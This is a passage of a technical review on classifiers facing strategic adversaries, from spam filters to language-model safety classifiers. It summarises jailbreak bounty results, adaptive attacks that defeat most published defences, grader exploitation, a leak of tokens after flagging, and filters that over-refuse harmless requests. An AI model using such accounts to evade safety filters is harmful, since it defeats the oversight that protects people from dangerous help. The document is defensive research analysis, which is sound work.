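Suppose legitimate mail scores 4.5, spam scores 5.5, and the defender knows only that the reach is between 2.5 and 3. Legitimate mail can always get down to 2, and spam can never get below 2.5. Any threshold from 2 up to, but not including, 2.5 therefore makes no errors, whatever the true reach is. Such a threshold exists whenever the range of possible reaches is narrower than the gap between the two groups' scores. The example for Theorem 3.1 doesn't meet this condition, because its range was 0.5 and its gap only 0.4.

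Levanon and Rosenfeld tested training against a range of possible costs, using artificial data with two features. The defender's estimate of the cost was four times too high, which for a quadratic cost means expecting people to move half as far as they do. Training on the estimate gave 74% accuracy. Minimising the worst risk over a wide range of costs that included the true one gave 91%, and training on the true cost gave almost 100%.

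With many features, a sender's reach depends on the filter's weights. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the most a sender can lower the score is $u_*\|\beta\|_{*,\Sigma}$. Here $u_*$ is the largest cost-weighted distance $\|\Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x)\|$ that is worth moving, and $\|\beta\|_{*,\Sigma}$ is the dual norm of the weights. If distances are Euclidean and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $s_j$,

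$$\|\beta\|_{*,\Sigma}=\sqrt{\sum_j \beta_j^2/s_j}\,.$$

If two features have weights 3 and 1, and a unit change costs 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the dual norm is $\sqrt{9/4+1/0.25}=2.5$, where the entries $s_j$ are the squares of these costs. The second feature contributes more to the sum, despite its smaller weight, because changing it costs a quarter as much.

Their loss subtracts this amount from every message's score before applying the hinge loss:

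$$\max\big\{0,\ 1-y\,\big(f_\beta(x)-u_*\|\beta\|_{*,\Sigma}\big)\big\}.$$

The surrogate loss for a given cost is never below the 0/1 loss after people have responded under that cost. It also avoids the jumps that occur when an edit becomes worthwhile.

A small dual norm makes mistakes about costs less harmful. In the filter with 1,000 features, equal weights led to an error rate of 50%. Suppose the defender instead makes each weight proportional to the square of the feature's cost, which gives the greatest separation between the classes for a given dual norm. This filter would still make almost no errors if the defender knew the costs exactly, and underestimating every cost by 5% now produces an error rate of only about 0.4%.

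Finding the worst cost in $\mathcal C$ is easy because the cost affects the loss only through one number, the dual norm. The average loss is piecewise linear in that number, so the algorithm checks only the ends of the range and the kinks between them. Because this maximum is exact, Danskin's theorem applies without the difficulty that PGD creates. But the loss is not convex in the weights, because helpful responses reduce the loss on legitimate mail. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld make it convex by adding a penalty $\lambda u_*\|\beta\|_{*,\Sigma}$, with $\lambda$ at least as large as the share of legitimate mail.

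Their Theorem 5.2 limits the error rate of the resulting classifier $\hat\beta$ after $T$ training steps on $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}R^{01}_c(\hat\beta)\ \le\ \min_\beta\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\tilde R_c(\beta)+E_{\text{train}}+E_{\text{data}} .$$

Here $R^{01}_c$ is the error rate after people respond under cost $c$, and $\tilde R_c$ is the average of the new loss plus the penalty. The term $E_{\text{train}}$ comes from stopping training after $T$ steps and is on the order of $LB/\sqrt T$, where $L$ bounds the size of the gradients and $B$ the size of the weights. The term $E_{\text{data}}$ comes from having only $n$ samples and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. It is larger when the weights, the inputs or $u_*$ are large, or when the defender wants more confidence. With enough training and data, both terms become negligible, so the classifier's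 worst-case error rate is at most about the lowest worst-case value of the penalised loss.

That value can be too high to be useful. In the earlier example of the filter with scores of 4.5 and 5.5, if half of all mail is legitimate, increasing the weight on the score raises the penalty faster than it lowers the loss. The penalised objective is therefore lowest at a weight of zero, where its value is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%, even though every threshold from 2 up to 2.5 makes no errors. With one feature and equally common classes, the bound is 100% whenever the largest possible reach is at least as wide as the gap between the classes.

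The defender can get a separate bound by measuring the worst loss of any trained classifier without the penalty and adding a statistical margin. If the weights, inputs and $u_*$ are each at most 1 in size, this margin is about 10 percentage points for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence.

Neither bound covers a true cost outside $\mathcal C$, unless some cost in the set gives the same reach for the chosen classifier. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that if the problem is smooth enough, the guarantee weakens gradually as the true cost moves away from the set. Without smoothness, the failure can be sudden. For example, with scores of 4.5 and 5.5, a threshold of 2.2 makes no errors for any reach from 2.3 to just under 3.3, but lets all the spam through at 3.3.

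### Averaging over possible attackers

A defender who plans for a set of possible costs treats an unlikely attacker as seriously as a common one. Bayesian defences instead assign probabilities to possible attackers. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender describes the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs with probability distributions. The defender then draws many possible attackers from these distributions, works out how each would respond, and chooses the decisions with the lowest expected loss. The method does not require the attacker to know or share the defender's beliefs.

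*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) models the problem as a Bayesian game in which the attacker has one of several possible objectives and the defender knows only how probable each one is. The number of possible classifiers grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs, but Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the equilibria need only threshold rules with a few parameters, which makes good classifiers practical to compute.

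Averaging over attacker types can lead to a different choice from minimising the worst case. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the defender believes that 90% of spammers are weak and 10% are strong. A lenient filter stops only the weak ones and blocks 1% of legitimate mail. A strict filter stops all spammers but blocks 20% of legitimate mail. The expected error rate is 5.5% for the lenient filter and 10% for the strict one, so a Bayesian defender chooses the lenient filter. If all spammers are in fact strong, the lenient filter's error rate is 50.5%. A defender who minimised the worst case would have chosen the strict filter and still had an error rate of 10%.

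The average does limit the risk from any attacker to whom the defender gave some probability. If the expected error rate is $\bar R$ and the true attacker had probability $\pi$, then

$$R_{\text{true}}\ \le\ \bar R/\pi ,$$

because the other attackers' contributions to the average cannot be negative. For the lenient filter and the strong spammers this gives 55%, close to the actual 50.5%. The bound becomes useless as $\pi$ approaches zero, and if the defender left the true attacker out altogether there is no bound at all.

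### Fitting a model of how people respond

A defender who can deploy several classifiers in turn can learn something about the costs from people's responses instead of guessing. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies a method in which the defender fits a model of how the data change in response to the deployed classifier, then chooses the classifier that would do best if the model were right.

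Their main theorem divides the excess risk, meaning the risk above that of the best classifier, into two parts. One comes from having the wrong kind of model and the other from having too little data to fit it. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the bound with explicit constants:

$$\text{excess risk}\ \le\ 4a\eta+4a\gamma b .$$

The loss lies between $-a$ and $a$. The misspecification $\eta$ bounds the total variation distance between the best model of the chosen kind and the true distribution, for every classifier the defender might deploy. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. The fitted parameters are within $b$ of the best ones, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the model's predictions change with its parameters.

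The model's prediction of risk is off by at most $2a(\eta+\gamma b)$ for both the chosen classifier and the truly best one. The chosen classifier's predicted risk is no higher than the best one's, so adding the two errors gives the bound. For error rates, subtracting one half from the 0/1 loss does not change the excess risk, so $a$ can be one half. If the model puts 5% of the probability in the wrong place and the defender has plenty of data, the chosen classifier's error rate is at most 10 percentage points above the lowest possible.

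More data shrinks only the second term. Lin and Zrnic still argue that a wrong model can be better than none, because a simple model needs little data, while a method that assumes nothing about responses learns slowly. The defender can control $\gamma$ by choosing the model, but $\eta$ depends on how people really behave.

This bound degrades gradually, unlike the guarantee that Theorem 3.1 rules out, because it measures the error in predicted responses instead of the error in costs. But it can still fail to limit the error rate. In the example with scores of 4.8 and 5.2, if the defender assumes a reach of 3 when it is 2.5, the defender is wrong about 90% of the mail at some thresholds, such as 2.5, where all the spam is expected to reach the threshold but none of it can. This makes $\eta$ at least 0.9, at which the bound allows any error rate.

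For the Gaussian classes, misjudging the attacker's reach by one standard deviation gives the wrong prediction for up to about 19% of messages, depending on the threshold. The bound then allows about 38 extra percentage points of error, while the exact formula gives 5.7.

A defender can also correct the classifier after each error. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a version of the perceptron, a simple online algorithm, that makes a limited number of mistakes even if the defender does not know how costly it is for people to make changes. The guarantee holds only if people respond rationally and their costs have a particular form.

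Ordinary online learning methods can fail when people edit their features in response to the classifier. The halving algorithm follows the majority vote of all the classifiers that have made no mistakes so far, so each mistake normally eliminates at least half of them. The survey reports that this algorithm can make infinitely many mistakes when people respond strategically. People respond to the classifier in use, so their edited features may not show how they would have responded to a different one. A modified algorithm makes on the order of $\Delta\ln|\mathcal H|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate classifiers and $\Delta$ is the largest number of edits available from any one input. With 1,024 candidates and ten possible edits, that is about 70 times a constant.

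### Costs that depend on the classifier

All these methods treat the costs as fixed, but a classifier can change them. When American colleges made standardised tests optional, demand for test preparation fell and spending moved to essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that chooses admission rules in two successive years. The college knows the first year's costs, and its first rule determines a set of possible costs for the second year. It minimises the first year's loss plus the worst second-year loss that any costs in this set could cause. It learns the true costs before it chooses the second rule.

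In a test on simulated applicants based on real admissions statistics, the method made 26.8 errors per 100 applicants in the first year, slightly more than the 25.9 of a rule that ignored future costs. In the second year it made 7.4 errors, compared with 23.7 for that rule. Only 2.3 unqualified applicants per 100 changed their features that year, compared with 16.5, because changes had become more expensive.

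The reason for the large difference in the second year is not entirely clear. Both colleges knew the costs by then, and when the costs are known, a linear classifier can cancel the effect of responses by shifting its threshold, however low the costs are. The extra errors must therefore come partly from the form of the classifier or the way it was trained. The cost model also depends on the size of the weights. Halving all the weights and the threshold leaves every decision the same, but it changes how much applicants can respond. With weights of 0.85 for test scores and 0.15 for activities, the amount by which applicants can raise their test scores can grow by a factor of at most 2.1. With half those weights, the limit is 1.3. Unless training fixes the overall scale of the weights, some of the gain could come from making them smaller.

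To make the problem solvable, Alhanouti and colleagues replace the dual norm with a larger, simpler quantity. This overstates how far applicants can move, so it overstates the loss from admitting unqualified applicants but understates the loss from rejecting qualified ones. The worst case they compute is therefore not a strict upper bound on the loss, even for costs inside the set. They defend the choice by arguing that admitting an unqualified applicant is the worse mistake. In the experiments, the second year's costs always came from the set the college had planned for, so the results don't show what happens when costs fall outside it.

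## Language-model safety filters trained on simulated attacks

Companies that run large language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about how to make a chemical weapon, but some users find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Many developers therefore add a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels prompts, answers or both as harmful or harmless and blocks the harmful ones. A jailbreak that gets past the filter is an evasion attack, and developers train filters largely on simulated attacks of this kind.

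### A threat model defined by meaning

The attacker starts with a harmful request $x$ and can send any text that gets the same help:

$$S(x)=\{x' : \text{the model's answer to } x' \text{ gives the help that } x \text{ asked for}\}.$$

This definition is clear enough, but nobody can calculate with it. For images, $S(x)$ was a ball around the original, and a verifier could bound a network's output over the whole ball. No known distance between texts works as well. A paraphrase can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it. A ball large enough to contain all the paraphrases would also contain a vast number of harmless prompts, and a filter that blocked everything in it would be useless. Conserved features, which helped with malicious PDFs, help little here because the attacker has to keep hardly any of the words in a request.

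A defender can still test one text at a time by running the model and judging its answer, much as researchers ran edited PDFs in a sandbox. This lets the defender count successful attacks, but not find the worst one.

A prompt that confuses the filter may also confuse the model, so evading the filter can leave the attacker with less useful answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this effect for two attacks of a kind that had evaded an earlier filter. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

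### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its method in 2025. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*, it starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. The developers then go through these steps:

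1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, along with answers to them.
2. Programs paraphrase, translate and otherwise rework these examples without changing their meaning.
3. A language model receives descriptions of known attacks and writes new ones.
4. The developers train one classifier on prompts and another on answers, adding a large pool of ordinary harmless text. The second classifier updates its score as each piece of the answer appears, so it can stop an answer halfway through.

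Steps 2 and 3 replace the attack oracle. But the simulated attacks come from known techniques, not from a search for the current classifier's weaknesses. The published method also has no equivalent of RAD's final check that the oracle finds no new attacks.

Sharma and colleagues found that filters generally became more robust with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of reworking. An alternative is to train the language model itself to refuse the attacks that testers find. In the team's early experiments, such training did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

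### Tests of the first generation

The best-known results in the 2025 paper come from two systems. Human testers attacked the first, a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

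The second system was practical to deploy, but its evaluation used a fixed set of attacks. It blocked 95% of 5,681 attacks that used methods left out of its training, while the model alone blocked 14%. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

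Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a 4.4% success rate for the remaining attacks. The 5,681 attempts all concerned the same ten questions, so they are not independent, and the rate for other questions could differ by much more than the sampling error for that many independent attempts, which would be about half a percentage point either way. The rate is also per attempt, so someone with 50 different attacks, each with an independent 4.4% chance of success, would get at least one answer about 90% of the time.

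Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because one answer may not be enough to make a weapon. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The report also describes a public challenge in which testers tried to get eight chemical-weapons questions past classifiers built in a similar way. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, four succeeded with all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Universal jailbreaks therefore existed for this filter, but they were hard to find.

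Some of the failures and successes had nothing to do with the classifiers. A language model graded the answers in the prototype test, and Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited this grading, getting answers that were probably much less useful than their scores implied. A software fault also let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

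### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed weaknesses that came from classifying prompts and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute, so they added a small classifier that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

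In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on Google's models, takes the same approach.

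Cunningham and colleagues tested each version with paid human testers. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Production requests refused | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
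| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system saves a lot of compute. If the separate classifiers add about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the figure reported in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%.

The refusal rate improved less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare the final system's 0.05% with 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 figure came from a different filter and a small sample of conversations. Their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. All these rates include requests that deserved to be blocked, so the rates of wrongful refusal are lower.

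The evidence suggests that robustness improved, but it rests on few findings. Even if the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a one in seven chance that the last would account for at most one of the 14 high-risk attacks found against the two. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The paid testers also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The paid testers had therefore missed a jailbreak that existed, and they may have missed one in the final system too.

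### Updating a filter after a few observed attacks

If some attacks will always get through, a developer can try to block each new kind soon after it appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how well this works. The defender received one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the defender retrained the filter on them. This resembles a round of RAD in which real attackers supply the first example and a program supplies the rest.

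The researchers tested the updated filter on new attacks of the same kind and on variants altered in ways the defender had not seen. Averaged over three language models, the best method reduced the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for the variants. The remaining success rate, as a share of the original rate, was therefore 16 times as high for the variants (6.4% compared with 0.4%).

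Much of the protection came from the imitations. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average over both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. A defence that searched for telltale patterns of characters did very well on attacks of the same kind, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants than the retrained classifier did. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

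Even the variants were related to attacks that the defender had seen, and nobody designed them to beat the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit the defender's response if they know how it works. The approach also depends on someone noticing the attack, and it is a poor defence where a single answer could do great harm. Defenders who updated image classifiers for new attack types had an advantage because they already had the attack program.

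Anthropic later repeated the test on about 16,000 prompts from its human testers, split by date. Training on imitations of the earlier half reduced the success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This reduction of about 95% is closer to Peng and colleagues' result for variants than to their result for attacks of the same kind. It may be the more realistic figure, since people's methods changed during the testing. The new classifier took under an hour to train, though deployment could take days. It also flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%, so this update more clearly inconvenienced legitimate users.

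Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a newer classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Like the 99.6%, this figure is for an attack the developer already had.

### What a developer can and cannot check

A developer can measure how often a given collection of attacks succeeds and how often the filter refuses harmless requests. The refusal rate for harmless requests is more dependable, because most ordinary users are not trying to change the result. The attack success rate supports the same kind of guarantee as a survival test against a queried attacker. That guarantee holds for new attacks from the same source, as long as the source does not change its methods.

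In tests in 2025 and 2026, defences that had looked strong on fixed sets of attacks often failed against adaptive attackers, who change their attacks to get past a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), such attackers beat most of the 12 defences tested more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives a less extreme comparison for instructions hidden in material that a model processes. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The gap was 11.5 percentage points on a second model, so the size of the error depends on the system as well as the attacker.

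To turn such measurements into a worst-case guarantee, a developer would have to know that the simulated attacks covered everything in $S(x)$, or at least how often the search missed an attack that works. Developers can't know either at present, because language-model filters lack an exact method to compare the search with, unlike linear filters and decision trees, and no verifier can bound the filter's score over all texts with a given meaning.

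According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built an automated attack system in 2026 and compared it with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. So in at least 23 cases the best human result understated what an attacker could achieve, and the automated result is also only a lower bound on what is achievable.

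Training on the stronger system's attacks should improve the filter, but developers would still have no way to tell when it had no weaknesses left. Anthropic says in the same document that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It had already said in its 2025 safeguards report that a precise robustness target was difficult to set, and that it aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm.

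Coverage can also fail simply because some traffic never reaches the classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A classifier's measured accuracy doesn't apply to such traffic. A developer can check for this gap, unlike gaps in the coverage of possible attacks.

### Filters on current models

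The newest Claude models depend heavily on these filters. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and access to it requires approval.

Uncertainty about attacks has made the filters stricter than their designers would like. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When they did, the user got an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. The 5% figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier filter, because a session can contain many requests and the new safeguards cover more subjects. In August, Anthropic cut Fable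 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 in September because the model was more capable. Its *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic's testing found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. At the end of November, the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).
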